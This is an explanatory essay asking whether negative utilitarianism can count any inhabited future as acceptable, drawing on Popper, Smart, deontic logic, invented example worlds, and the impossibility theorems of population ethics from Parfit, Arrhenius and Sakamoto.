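# Can negative utilitarianism describe an acceptable future other than an empty world?

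## What is the problem with an ethics that only minimises suffering?

Negative utilitarianism is a family of ethical views on which reducing suffering matters more than promoting happiness. In its strict form, happiness counts for nothing, and one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains less total suffering. A world with no one in it contains no suffering, so on the strict view no inhabited world can be better, however happy its inhabitants are. Critics think this refutes the view. Some defenders accept the conclusion, while others look for a version of the view on which an inhabited world could be acceptable.

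### Terms

A possible world is a complete history of how things could go, including everyone who ever lives. A sentient being is one whose experiences can be good or bad for it, which includes humans and at least many animals. An empty world, which some writers call the "null outcome", is a possible world without sentient beings. It can still contain oceans, weather and working machines.

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better or worse, not of which acts are right. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), treats every form of negative utilitarianism as an axiology joined to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one that leads to the best outcome. Someone who accepts only the axiology may think that an empty world would be better than ours and still deny that anyone may kill to bring it about. Simon Knutsson (2017), in a paper for the journal *Inquiry*,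 similarly distinguishes the best-known argument against negative utilitarianism, which is about violence and killing, from the general complaint that the view gives suffering too much weight. Whether negative utilitarianism allows for an acceptable inhabited future is mainly a matter of axiology.

The problem also belongs to population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Comparing an inhabited world with an empty one is the extreme case, because the empty world has no one for whom things could go better or worse. Many theories in this field rely on a zero level of welfare, above which a life is worth living and below which it is not.

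Write H(w) for the total happiness in a world w and S(w) for the total suffering, with neither figure ever below zero. Total utilitarianism, the usual rival, subtracts one from the other:

w is better than v when H(w) − S(w) is greater than H(v) − S(v).

Strict negative utilitarianism drops the happiness:

w is better than v when S(w) is smaller than S(v).

If only suffering counts, two worlds with the same amount of it are equally good. An empty world has none, so no world can be better. An inhabited world can at best equal an empty one, and only if no one there ever suffers. Under total utilitarianism, an empty world scores zero, but other worlds can score higher or lower.

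The zero level makes no difference in the strict view. Most people would place a long and happy life with one toothache far above the zero level, but in the strict view adding that life makes the world worse, because the toothache raises S.

### Popper's remark and Smart's name for it

The idea goes back to Karl Popper (1945), who set it out in an endnote to the chapter on utopian politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He held that suffering and happiness are not morally symmetrical. A person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, but there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway. He also objected to the utilitarian formula "Maximize pleasure" because it assumes a single continuous scale on which pain is simply negative pleasure. He wrote that, morally, "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", and least of all one man's pain by another man's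 pleasure. He proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness.

Later summaries tend to omit parts of the note. Popper conceded that rational argument could not completely settle the point. He compared his proposal with his philosophy of science, in which researchers make progress by eliminating false theories rather than by establishing true ones. He also said that where suffering is unavoidable, as with hunger in a famine, people should share it as equally as possible. This last demand goes beyond strict negative utilitarianism, under which only the total amount of suffering matters, not who bears it.

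Popper was thinking about government. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought misery was a clearer target for policy than happiness and easier for citizens to agree on. He also feared that planners with a vision of perfect happiness would sacrifice one generation for the sake of the next. These reasons concern how to govern people who already exist, and they have no obvious bearing on whether it would be better if no one existed.

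Ninian Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism*, a two-page note published in *Mind* in 1958, treated Popper's remark as a general moral principle and gave it its name. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Popper with the name, but the passages it quotes from him do not contain it, and both Ord and Knutsson credit Smart.) Smart objected that the principle would oblige a ruler who could painlessly destroy humanity to do so, and this objection has dominated discussion of the view ever since. He knew that Popper had also proposed two other principles, tolerance towards the tolerant and resistance to tyranny, but he thought that anyone who took the reduction of suffering seriously would have to override them.

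According to Ord, Popper replied that Smart's conclusion would follow if "minimise suffering" were the criterion of right action, but that he had offered it only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. Smart's brother, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, agreed in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that a charitable reader should not take Popper for a negative utilitarian in that strict sense. A critic drew the strict theory from Popper's note, so it is fairer to judge it on its merits than to treat it as Popper's considered ethics.

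Ord and Knutsson disagree about whether anyone else has held this view. Ord wrote in 2013 that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher ever had. In a reply to that essay, Knutsson (2016) lists counterexamples. J. W. N. Watkins called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian", and Thomas Metzinger proposed that the overall amount of conscious suffering should be as small as possible. Several others on the list hold a milder view, which gives happiness some weight but suffering more, so the list is better evidence that philosophers have held some form of negative utilitarianism than that they have held the strict form. Knutsson himself, however, defends the strict weighting in the *Inquiry* paper, arguing that happiness deserves no moral weight because nothing has positive final value for anyone. He argues that when we call an experience good for a person, we can only mean that the person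 would otherwise have been worse off.

### Six invented worlds

The theories are easier to compare when we use each one to rank the same cases. The six worlds below and their numbers are invented. People are the only sentient beings in these worlds, and one unit of suffering is one mild headache.

| World | Who is there | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
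| Mindless | No sentient beings, but elaborate machinery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untroubled | 10 people | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Near-paradise | 1,000 people | 10,000 | 1 (one mild headache) | 9,999 |
| Mixed | 100 people | 600 | 400 (some of it unbearable) | 200 |
| Miserable | 100 people | 100 | 900 (much of it unbearable) | −800 |

Strict negative utilitarianism uses only the suffering column. It ranks Empty, Mindless and Untroubled tied for first, followed by Near-paradise, Mixed and Miserable. Total utilitarianism uses the last column, which gives the order Near-paradise, Mixed, Untroubled, then Empty and Mindless tied, then Miserable. Under both theories, Miserable is worse than no world at all. The theories differ most over Near-paradise, where a thousand people live very well and one of them once has a headache. Strict negative utilitarianism ranks this world below Empty because of that headache.

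Mindless is also an empty world as defined above, since no one is in it, but it lets us separate the absence of feeling from the absence of everything. We include Mixed because totals can hide extreme suffering. Its inhabitants have on average two more units of happiness than suffering, but a few of them could still suffer unbearably. A reader who feels that Mixed is worse than Empty, and that Near-paradise is better than Empty, already disagrees with both theories.

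The table rests on two assumptions that philosophers dispute. One is that happiness and suffering can be measured on a common scale, without which the last column would be meaningless. Popper denied this. Ord also sees no natural unit for the two, and he uses this as an objection to the milder views, on which suffering only counts for more than happiness. Knutsson replies that any such difficulty applies equally to traditional utilitarianism, which also requires weighing the two against each other. The strict view avoids the problem because it doesn't require comparing happiness with anything.

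The other assumption is that Untroubled could exist, which depends partly on where suffering begins. Knutsson observes that a healthy person sprinting for a bus may or may not count as suffering, depending on where one sets the zero point for experiences. If every itch and every moment of impatience is suffering, ten people can hardly live a day without some of it. If only states that are bad on the whole count, a life without suffering is at least conceivable. The formula doesn't specify where suffering begins, so strict negative utilitarians need to decide this before they can say whether any inhabited world ties with Empty.

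### Three different failures

Ranking worlds by how much suffering they contain does not determine which are acceptable. That also requires a limit on how much suffering is tolerable. If the limit is zero, Empty, Mindless and Untroubled are acceptable. If it is one unit, Near-paradise is acceptable too. The charge that negative utilitarianism offers no acceptable future is therefore ambiguous and could mean at least three different complaints.

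Strict negative utilitarianism avoids the complaint that no world is acceptable. Even with the cut-off at zero, it has a single requirement, and Empty meets it. No world is acceptable under a value system whose requirements contradict each other. Suppose someone requires a world in which people bear great pain with courage, but also requires that no one in it ever feels pain. Empty fails the first requirement, and every world that meets the first fails the second, so the set of worlds that meet all the requirements (the satisfying set) has no members.

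A second complaint is that, on the strict view, only worlds without sentient beings are acceptable. The view alone does not imply this, since Untroubled contains no more suffering than Empty. It follows if we add the premise that sentient life cannot exist without some suffering. That premise rules out Untroubled as a possible world, and with the cut-off at zero only Empty and Mindless remain. The premise is strong, and Smart's objection did not need it. He assumed only that the people alive on a given day would suffer somewhat before they died naturally, which is a fact about human beings and not about every conceivable mind.

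The remaining complaint is that an inhabited world may be acceptable in theory but never the best choice in practice. Suppose someone can bring about either Empty or Untroubled, but there is a one in a hundred chance that somebody in Untroubled will get a headache. The expected suffering is 0 for Empty and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for the attempt at Untroubled. If the strict view applies to expected results, which Knutsson regards as one legitimate way to state it, Empty is the right choice, even though Untroubled as the table describes it is exactly as good. The same is true of any risk above zero, however small, because no amount of happiness can outweigh it.

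These complaints need different remedies. The only way to resolve contradictory demands is to give up or weaken one of them. A rule that lets happiness decide between worlds with equal suffering would rank Untroubled above Empty, but it would not change the result in the gamble just described, because the options there differ in expected suffering.

The first kind of failure raises the questions of whether a value system can have no acceptable world at all and whether the impossibility theorems of population ethics, which prove that certain attractive requirements conflict, condemn every theory in the field. Smart's objection and the search for a modified negative utilitarianism concern the other two kinds. To avoid those failures, a theory must rank an inhabited world above an empty one, and must still do so when the future is uncertain. The way rival theories rank the empty world shows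 whether a preference for it is unique to negative utilitarianism. Studies of how people weigh suffering against happiness and extinction bear on whether that preference is a fault in a theory or merely an unwelcome result.

A preference for complex or interesting futures could serve as a fallback value, deciding whenever the main system yields no verdict, an unacceptable verdict or a tie. The tie between Empty and Untroubled is the easiest case, since ten people leading their lives are presumably more interesting than nothing. Mindless is harder because its machinery may be more intricate than anything those ten people do.

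## Can a value system have no acceptable world at all?

In 1980 the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus gave a test for whether rules of conduct contradict each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* reports, she called a set of rules consistent if people could obey all of them, in every circumstance, in at least one possible world. A set is inconsistent if there is "no possible world, in which all the rules are satisfiable". The same test works for a value system's requirements on whole worlds, which are consistent if at least one possible world meets them all.

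Marcus wanted to show that a moral dilemma does not discredit the rules that produce it. In a dilemma, someone ought to do each of two things, could do either, cannot do both, and neither duty outweighs the other. A defence lawyer, for example, must keep a client's secrets and must also tell the court if the client lies under oath. These duties often collide, but they would not in a world where clients never lied under oath, so the rules are consistent. A single rule can also conflict with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. Only the guard prevents her from fulfilling her duty to save each child. In a milder example from Terrance McConnell's *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (1988), two parents have each promised a daughter the same doll, and the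 promises conflict only because the shop has one left. He argues that under a plausible form of utilitarianism each parent ought to buy it.

The test is easy to pass. McConnell points out that it is no comfort to the lawyer to hear that her duties are compatible in some other world. He also notes that a code could avoid conflicts between people by demanding very little, for instance only that everyone stay silent and celibate. A code of only prohibitions is always consistent, because an empty world has no one to break it. The requirement that there be no suffering also passes, because an empty world contains none. A value system can therefore lack any acceptable world only if an empty world violates at least one of its requirements, such as a demand that someone exist.

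### Acceptable worlds in deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. In its standard version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains, certain worlds count as acceptable from the standpoint of any given world. Something is obligatory if it is true in all the acceptable worlds, and permissible if it is true in at least one. One principle of the system is that obligations never conflict:

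not both O(p) and O(not-p), where O(p) means "it is obligatory that p".

This principle depends on the assumption that at least one world is acceptable. If p and not-p were both obligatory, p would be both true and false in every acceptable world. No world can be like that, so p and not-p cannot both be obligatory if there is even one acceptable world. If there are none, every statement is true in all acceptable worlds, in the way that all the unicorns in an empty stable are white and all of them are black, so p and not-p are both obligatory. Logicians therefore stipulate that there is always at least one acceptable world. Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson, who independently developed a related system, made the assumption explicit with an axiom that it is possible for all normative demands to be met.

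The standard logic asks for more than Marcus does, because it requires an acceptable world from the standpoint of every world, including ours. It therefore leaves no room for the lawyer's dilemma. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, sets out the clash as three claims that cannot all be true:

- There are genuine dilemmas, in which someone ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both.
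- If someone ought to do something, they can do it.
- If someone ought to do A and ought to do B, they ought to do both.

By the third claim, the person in the dilemma ought to do both A and B. By the second, they can do both, which contradicts the first. McConnell gives up the first claim, arguing that there is usually something the person ought to do, even if nobody knows what it is. Marcus's defenders can accept that dilemmas exist and drop one of the other two claims. Either way, a dilemma in our world does not settle whether some other world would meet every requirement.

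Permissions can also make a code inconsistent. In *Normative Inconsistency*, Gillman Payette (2017) describes a definition by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, on which a code is consistent only if people can follow it. Each thing it permits must be compatible with everything it requires. Take a code that requires zero suffering and permits sentient beings to exist. An empty world meets the requirement. But if sentient life always involves some suffering, nobody can use the permission without breaking the requirement, so the code is inconsistent in von Wright's sense. This is a more exact version of the complaint that strict negative utilitarianism accepts only worlds without sentient beings.

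### Three requirements and six worlds

Suppose someone requires that a world contain no suffering, at least one sentient being, and total happiness of at least 100. None of the six worlds meets all three requirements.

| World | No suffering | At least one sentient being | Happiness of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Yes | No | No |
| Mindless | Yes | No | No |
| Untroubled | Yes | Yes | No (50) |
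| Near-paradise | No (1) | Yes | Yes (10,000) |
| Mixed | No (400) | Yes | Yes (600) |
| Miserable | No (900) | Yes | Yes (100) |

The requirements are still consistent. The ten people in Untroubled have five units of happiness each. With twenty such people, the world would contain 20 × 5 = 100 units of happiness and still no suffering, so it would pass. The six worlds did not include one that was large enough. By contrast, no addition to the list would satisfy someone who requires both that people bear great pain with courage and that no one feel pain.

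Some worlds fall between these two cases. We can describe them without contradiction, but they could not exist, given the laws of nature or the nature of minds. If sentient life cannot avoid suffering, the larger Untroubled is one of them. Other worlds could have existed but are no longer attainable. Since a possible world includes its past, suffering that has already happened counts against every world that could still come about. If "no suffering" applies to the whole of history, no future can meet it, not even one without sentient beings.

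The logician Charles Hamblin, whose work Payette also describes, used the word "quandary" for a situation in which every available move breaks a rule. Some codes never lead to a quandary, while under others a person has to choose the right sequence of moves to avoid one. If a code requires that there be no suffering in the whole of history, we are in a quandary that we could not have prevented by any choice.

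One way out is to take unchangeable facts as given and aim for the best that remains. Bas van Fraassen's *The Logic of Conditional Obligation* (1972) develops a logic for this, in which worlds can be more or less ideal rather than only ideal or non-ideal. If C describes what will be true whatever we do, we can aim only for the higher-valued outcomes among those in which C is true. For a strict negative utilitarian, C includes all past suffering, so the aim becomes to minimize further suffering.

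### Requirements and rankings

Van Fraassen replaces a requirement with a ranking. A requirement only divides worlds into those that pass and those that fail, while a ranking can also place some failing worlds above others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* points out, the standard semantics only sorts worlds into pass and fail, so a world that narrowly misses an obligation and a world full of horrors are both just unacceptable.

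There are several ways to get from a ranking to a set of acceptable worlds. The strictest is to accept only the best, which requires that there be a best. *Deontic Logic* calls this requirement the "limit assumption". A more lenient principle, which *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* proposes as the basis for deontic logic, is that anything better than something permitted is itself permitted. The acceptable worlds are then the top part of the ranking, however far down it extends. Strict negative utilitarianism ranks Empty above Near-paradise, so on this principle a strict negative utilitarian who permits Near-paradise must also permit Empty. A total utilitarian can permit Near-paradise without permitting Empty, because total utilitarianism ranks Empty lower.

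If there are finitely many options, and a ranking compares every pair and is transitive, there is always a best option, possibly tied with others. (A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.) You can find it by comparing the first two options, keeping the better one, comparing that with the next, and so on through the list. By transitivity, the last option kept is at least as good as all the others, including those it was never directly compared with.

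Without transitivity, a ranking can go in a circle. Someone might prefer Untroubled to Empty, because ten people living without suffering are better than no one. The same person might prefer Near-paradise to Untroubled, because the happiness of a thousand people is worth one headache. But they might also prefer Empty to Near-paradise, because no one should have to suffer to create happiness that nobody would have missed. Each preference has some plausibility, but whichever of the three worlds this person picks, they prefer another.

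Circular preferences are a different problem from a contradiction. In an essay on why people who deny objective moral truths should still do ethics, Joe Carlsmith points out that nobody can decide both to buy a suit and not to buy it, but a person can have circular preferences and act on each of them when only two options are available. The usual objection is that such a person would pay for one swap after another and end up where they started, with less money. Carlsmith doubts that this happens often, and a person who sees it coming can choose one option and stick to it. Removing the circle would also require the person to give up a preference they really had.

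Carlsmith has a better argument against circular preferences, based on lotteries. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives an even chance of an apple or a pear, and the other an even chance of an orange or grapes. The first seems better, because apples beat oranges and pears beat grapes. But the second also seems better, because grapes beat apples and oranges beat pears. Carlsmith concedes that he did not state the general principle behind this argument correctly. Still, anyone who accepts both comparisons must contradict themselves by saying that each lottery is better than the other.

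A transitive ranking can also lack a best option if there are infinitely many worlds. Take a series of worlds like Untroubled with one person, two people, three people and so on, where each person has five units of happiness. Total utilitarianism gives them scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on without end, so there is always a better one. Van Fraassen allowed for such cases. On his account, A ought to be the case if some attainable world where A is true is better than every attainable world where it is false. In this series, there ought to be at least 20 people, because the world with 20 scores 100 and no smaller one scores more than 95. The same reasoning shows that there ought to be at least 21 people, at least 22, and so on for every number. Any finite number of these obligations can be met together, but no world in the series meets them all, so the satisfying set is empty even though the ranking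 is consistent.

Strict negative utilitarianism avoids both problems. It scores each world by a single number, so its ranking cannot be circular, and Empty already has the best possible score, so improvement cannot go on endlessly. Endless improvement can arise only if the comparison is limited to inhabited worlds. If every sentient life contains some suffering, but the amount can always be smaller, there may be no best inhabited world.

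### What it costs to repair inconsistent requirements

Suppose the six worlds are the only options, so no available world meets all three requirements. The requirements can then be repaired in the same ways as requirements that contradict each other in every possible world.

The simplest fix is to drop a requirement. Without the one about happiness, Untroubled passes. Without the one about suffering, Near-paradise passes, but so do Mixed and Miserable. Dropping the demand for a sentient being changes nothing, because a world cannot have 100 units of happiness without someone to feel it. A gentler option is to weaken a requirement. If one unit of suffering is tolerable, Near-paradise is the only world that passes. All these changes mean giving up a value that the person thought they held. A fixed order of priority would settle which requirement gives way, but *Moral Dilemmas* cites an objection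 from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that for most pairs of principles, neither should always take priority. For example, keeping promises matters less than preventing a serious harm, but an important promise may matter more than preventing a mild harm. An order of priority also cannot help Sophie, because her conflict comes from a single principle.

One can also refuse to choose and accept any world that meets as many requirements as can be met together. Two combinations of requirements are as large as possible. Untroubled has no suffering and at least one sentient being, while Near-paradise, Mixed and Miserable have at least one sentient being and enough happiness. Some philosophers treat Sophie's case this way, holding that her real duty is to save one child or the other. This approach gives a bad result for the six worlds. Miserable becomes acceptable while Empty does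 not, because the amount of suffering no longer matters once a combination leaves out the requirement about it. Requiring only what the two combinations share is no better, since they share only the requirement that there be a sentient being.

Another approach is to choose the option with the smallest violation. Von Wright suggested minimising evil when obligations conflict, and McConnell similarly argued in 1978 that a person ought to choose the least evil option if there is one. They may regret what they lost, but they have not done wrong. The result then depends on how one measures a violation. Counting broken requirements gives the same bad result as before, because Miserable breaks one and Empty breaks two.

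Measuring the size of each shortfall works better. If a missing unit of happiness, an excess unit of suffering and a missing sentient being each count as 1, Near-paradise has a shortfall of 1, Untroubled 50, Empty and Mindless 101, Mixed 400 and Miserable 900. This order will suit someone who thinks Near-paradise is better than Empty and Mixed is worse than Empty. But the order depends on the weights. If a unit of suffering counts for more than 50, Untroubled moves ahead of Near-paradise. If it counts for more than 101, Empty does too. The method also needs the common scale for happiness and suffering that Popper rejected.

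Someone who rejects such a scale can say that some worlds are not comparable. One world is then better than another only if it meets all the same requirements and at least one more. Untroubled is better than Empty by this standard, since both are free of suffering and only Untroubled has anyone in it. Empty and Near-paradise are not comparable, because each meets a requirement that the other fails. This standard does not hide the conflict, but if those two are the only options, it gives no verdict, and the decision has to rest on something else, such as a fallback value. Worse, Empty and Miserable are not comparable either, though few people would hesitate to choose between them.

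### Do contradictory intuitions explode?

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, a result known as the principle of explosion. Suppose that p and not-p are both true, and let q be any statement. Since p is true, "p or q" is true. But p is also false, so q must be true.

Some commentators on negative utilitarianism think something similar happens in ethics. They argue that moral intuitions contradict each other, so reasonable assumptions can lead to any conclusion. The contradictions do little harm in ordinary life but could matter a great deal in unfamiliar situations, such as a choice about vast future populations.

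Conflicting obligations, however, are not in themselves a contradiction. The negation of "you ought to do A" is "it is not the case that you ought to do A", whereas "you ought not to do A" is a second obligation. Payette therefore distinguishes logical from normative inconsistency, and a code can be normatively inconsistent without being logically inconsistent.

An explosion requires further assumptions, which standard deontic logic supplies. If p and not-p are both obligatory, and separate obligations combine into one, then "p and not-p" is obligatory. If whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory, then everything is obligatory, because everything follows from a contradiction. The same result follows if "obligatory" means "true in all acceptable worlds", because when there are no acceptable worlds, every statement is trivially true in all of them. Someone who demanded both courage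 in pain and the absence of pain would then be obliged both to bring about Miserable and to prevent it.

When people notice that their principles lead to something terrible, they usually stop following them. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he would switch to other axioms if his own had terrible implications, and that if every set did, he would refuse to extend them to infinity. Carlsmith, who discusses Alexander's view, agrees that no argument can force someone to act on a conclusion they reject. But refusing to follow an argument does not make it possible to satisfy incompatible demands. It also leaves a person without general principles when intuition gives no answer, and without a way to find out that an intuition is wrong. Carlsmith observes that slaveholders could have defended themselves by saying that they were going with their intuitions.

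Logicians can also block the explosion. As *Moral Dilemmas* recounts, Bernard Williams and van Fraassen argued from the existence of dilemmas that separate obligations do not always combine. Two conflicting duties then never merge into a duty to do the impossible. But some ordinary inferences then need a separate justification, such as the step from a duty to visit a sick friend and a duty to bring medicine to a duty to do both. Others reject the rule that whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory, which has a good deal of intuitive appeal. Giving up the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden has less support. E. J. Lemmon, who accepted that dilemmas exist, thought that deontic logic without this principle would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

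The comparison with explosion is therefore too strong, because a conflict implies every conclusion only under particular rules of inference, and those rules are open to dispute. The part of the argument about unfamiliar cases is more convincing. Someone who wants suffering to end and sentient life to continue may never have to choose between the two in daily life, but must do so to rank Empty against Near-paradise.

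## Do the impossibility theorems show that every theory of population ethics fails?

Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, published in *Reasons and Persons* in 1984, is the best-known case of circular preferences in population ethics. Philosophers and economists have since proved a series of impossibility theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations can meet all of a set of attractive conditions. These theorems are the strongest evidence that plausible moral requirements can be impossible to satisfy together.

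### The mere addition paradox

The paradox compares three populations. Welfare measures how good a whole life is for the person living it, and a life with welfare above 0 is worth living. Everyone in these populations has such a life.

| Population | Who is there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A+ | The same 10 people at 10, and 90 others at 1 | 190 | 1.9 |
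| Z | 100 people at 2 | 200 | 2 |

Many people find these three judgements attractive:

- A+ is at least as good as A. The first ten people are just as well off, and the other ninety have lives worth living.
- Z is better than A+. Ten people lose 8 units each, or 80 in all, while ninety people gain 1 unit each, or 90 in all. Z has a higher total and a higher average, and everyone gets the same.
- A is better than Z, because ten excellent lives are better than a hundred lives barely worth living.

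The first two judgements together imply that Z is better than A, which contradicts the third.

Parfit called the claim that populations like Z can be better the Repugnant Conclusion. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) states it as the claim that for any perfectly equal population with very high welfare, there is a better population in which everyone has very low positive welfare. The same steps can lead below a welfare of 2, which may not sound so bad. Adding 1,990 people at 0.05 to A brings the total to 199.5, and leveling everyone to 0.1 then raises it to 200. Sakamoto (2024) points out in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* that the conclusion does not require astronomical numbers. Under total utilitarianism, 101 people at 1 are better than A.

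Some readers will reject the first judgement because A+ does nothing for the original ten people and introduces inequality. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas gives a short general proof in which the original people also gain. For example, the first step could raise the ten people from 10 to 11 and add ninety people at 1. Levelling then gives 100 people at 2, with the same total of 200. Finally, everyone rises to 3. Anyone who accepts all the steps must conclude that 100 people at 3 are better than A. Rejecting the first step means objecting to a change that benefits all ten original people and gives ninety others lives worth living.

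A theory that ranks populations by their average welfare rejects it, because the average falls. But the average view has a worse problem. Suppose we can add to A either 100 people at 1 or one person at −1. The first option lowers the average to 200/110, or about 1.8, and the second only to 99/11, or 9. The average view therefore ranks the second option higher, even though it adds a person whose life is not worth living. Arrhenius (2000) named this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*.

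### Arrhenius's theorem

Some philosophers, including J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare and Torbjörn Tännsjö, accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so a theorem that assumes it is false will not persuade them. Arrhenius therefore looked for a weaker assumption, which is that the Very Repugnant Conclusion is false. According to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, a population of terrible lives and lives barely worth living can be better than a population of excellent lives, no matter how many terrible lives the first population contains. Total utilitarianism implies this too. A hundred people at −10 and 1,101 people at 1 have a total welfare of 101, which is more than the 100 in A.

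The theorem says that no ranking of populations meets all five of the following conditions, which apply when other things are equal:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone better off than anyone in the other, the equal population is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: one person's slight loss can be outweighed by raising enough other people from barely good lives to excellent ones.
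- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one of the best-off people can be outweighed by raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding them.
- Weak Quality Addition: whatever population already exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of barely good lives.

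Each condition requires little. Weak Non-Sadism, for example, allows adding one bad life to be better than adding a billion mediocre ones, as long as adding some larger number of bad lives is not.

The proof builds a circle of five populations. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are the three lowest levels at which a life is worth living.

| Population | Who is there | Why it is at least as good as the one above |
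|---|---|---|
| First | A huge crowd at level 3 | |
| Second | Some excellent lives and a small group at level 3 | Weak Quality Addition, with help from General Non-Extreme Priority |
| Third | More excellent lives and some terrible ones | General Non-Extreme Priority: part of the small group rises to excellent lives while the rest falls to terrible ones |
| Fourth | The same excellent lives and a huge crowd at level 1 | Weak Non-Sadism: good lives take the place of the terrible ones |
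| Fifth | A huge crowd, some at level 2 and some at level 1 | Non-Elitism: the people with excellent lives drop to level 2, and enough others rise to join them |

The first and fifth populations are the same size by construction. Everyone is at level 3 in the first and at level 1 or 2 in the fifth, so Egalitarian Dominance implies that the first is better. But each population in the list is at least as good as the one above it, so by transitivity the fifth is at least as good as the first.

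The large changes in the table come from many small ones. General Non-Extreme Priority allows only a slight loss to one person, but the proof applies it repeatedly until several people have gone from barely good lives to terrible ones.

Thomas found a mistake in the published proof and could establish only a slightly weaker result. The contradiction can be proved if Weak Quality Addition is strengthened slightly, so that the same number of terrible lives, at the same level of badness, works for every existing population. Thomas thinks the corrected result is not much less repugnant than the original, so the correction does little to help anyone hoping to escape the theorem.

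### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that no ranking meets all five conditions, but it does not rule out an acceptable world. A theory that violates one condition can still rank every world and have a best one among those available. Total utilitarianism, for example, violates Weak Quality Addition but still ranks Near-paradise first among the six worlds.

Arrhenius draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false, and that no moral theory seems justifiable, because a justified theory arguably has to be consistent. The first claim follows if we believe all five conditions. The second also requires the premise that a justified theory must respect all of those beliefs, and we have little reason to accept this premise once we know that one of them is false.

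A version of the theorem about choice comes closer to implying that nothing is acceptable. Arrhenius reports that the conditions can be restated as claims about what a person ought to choose, without assuming that "better than" is transitive. In some situations, the restated conditions forbid every available act. A person faces this moral dilemma only if they accept all the conditions and must choose among populations that make the conditions conflict. In a choice between Near-paradise and Miserable, none of the five conditions gives any reason to pick Miserable.

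### Where strict negative utilitarianism stands

Suppose that no one in A, A+ or Z ever suffers, so that low welfare just means little happiness. Strict negative utilitarianism then ranks all three populations as equally good. It agrees that A+ is at least as good as A, but denies that Z is better than A+ and that A is better than Z. It therefore avoids both the circle and the Repugnant Conclusion. The drawback is that it also denies that more welfare, equally shared, is better. On this view, it makes no difference whether the hundred people in Z have a welfare level of 2 or 10.

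The result changes if the lives with low welfare include some suffering. Suppose that each of the ninety extra people in A+ has two units of happiness and a headache that counts as one unit of suffering, and each person in Z has three units of happiness and the same headache. The welfare figures are the same as before, but A contains no suffering, A+ contains 90 units and Z contains 100. Under strict negative utilitarianism, A is then better than A+, and A+ is better than Z. This matches the common opinion that A is better than Z, but only because the people in Z have headaches and the people in A do not.

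If we assume for simplicity that good lives contain only happiness and bad lives only suffering, strict negative utilitarianism violates two of Arrhenius's five conditions. It violates Egalitarian Dominance because it is indifferent between degrees of happiness, and General Non-Extreme Priority because, on this view, no number of excellent lives can make up for a slight increase in one person's suffering. It meets Non-Elitism, Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition. Total utilitarianism violates only one of the five. Counting violations is crude, since some may be much worse than others, but it shows that defenders of the strict view cannot simply reply that every theory is in the same position.

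### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The simplest reply to the mere addition paradox is to give up the judgement that A is better than Z. Sakamoto reports that Stéphane Zuber and others argued in a 2021 joint statement that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion should not be the main and exclusive aim in the search for an acceptable theory. On this view, a theory can imply the conclusion and still be worth considering, which is a more modest claim than that the conclusion is true.

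This reply does not avoid Arrhenius's theorem, because the theorem's five conditions do not include the falsity of the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who accepts that conclusion must still decide whether enough barely good lives can outweigh terrible ones. Arrhenius suggests that one could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion by giving suffering more weight than positive welfare. But a larger fixed weight is not enough. If each unit below zero counts a hundred times as much as a unit above it, the hundred people at −10 count for −100,000. Adding 100,101 people at 1 then brings the total to 101, which is again better than A. Avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion requires either a weight that no amount of happiness can overcome or a limit on how much value barely good lives can add.

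### Weakening a condition

Sakamoto examines the effect of giving up one condition at a time. His first theorem shows that no ranking can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion while meeting four other conditions. Two are mild requirements for equality and for higher welfare. The third is continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in the ranking when welfare changes slightly. The fourth is that if someone is added at exactly zero welfare, a large enough gain for everyone else can keep the world from becoming worse.

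If we drop the last condition, a ranking can avoid both conclusions. It adds a bounded measure of total welfare to a kind of average that falls to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below. Sakamoto objects that adding one person at zero welfare could then ruin a galaxy with trillions of happy people.

If we drop continuity instead, we can rank worlds first by the welfare of people at or below the zero level, and consider happier people only to break ties. This resembles negative utilitarianism, but it looks at whole lives. The headache in Near-paradise doesn't count against that world as long as the person's life is above the zero level overall. The drawback is that adding one life slightly below zero makes any world worse, no matter how much everyone else gains.

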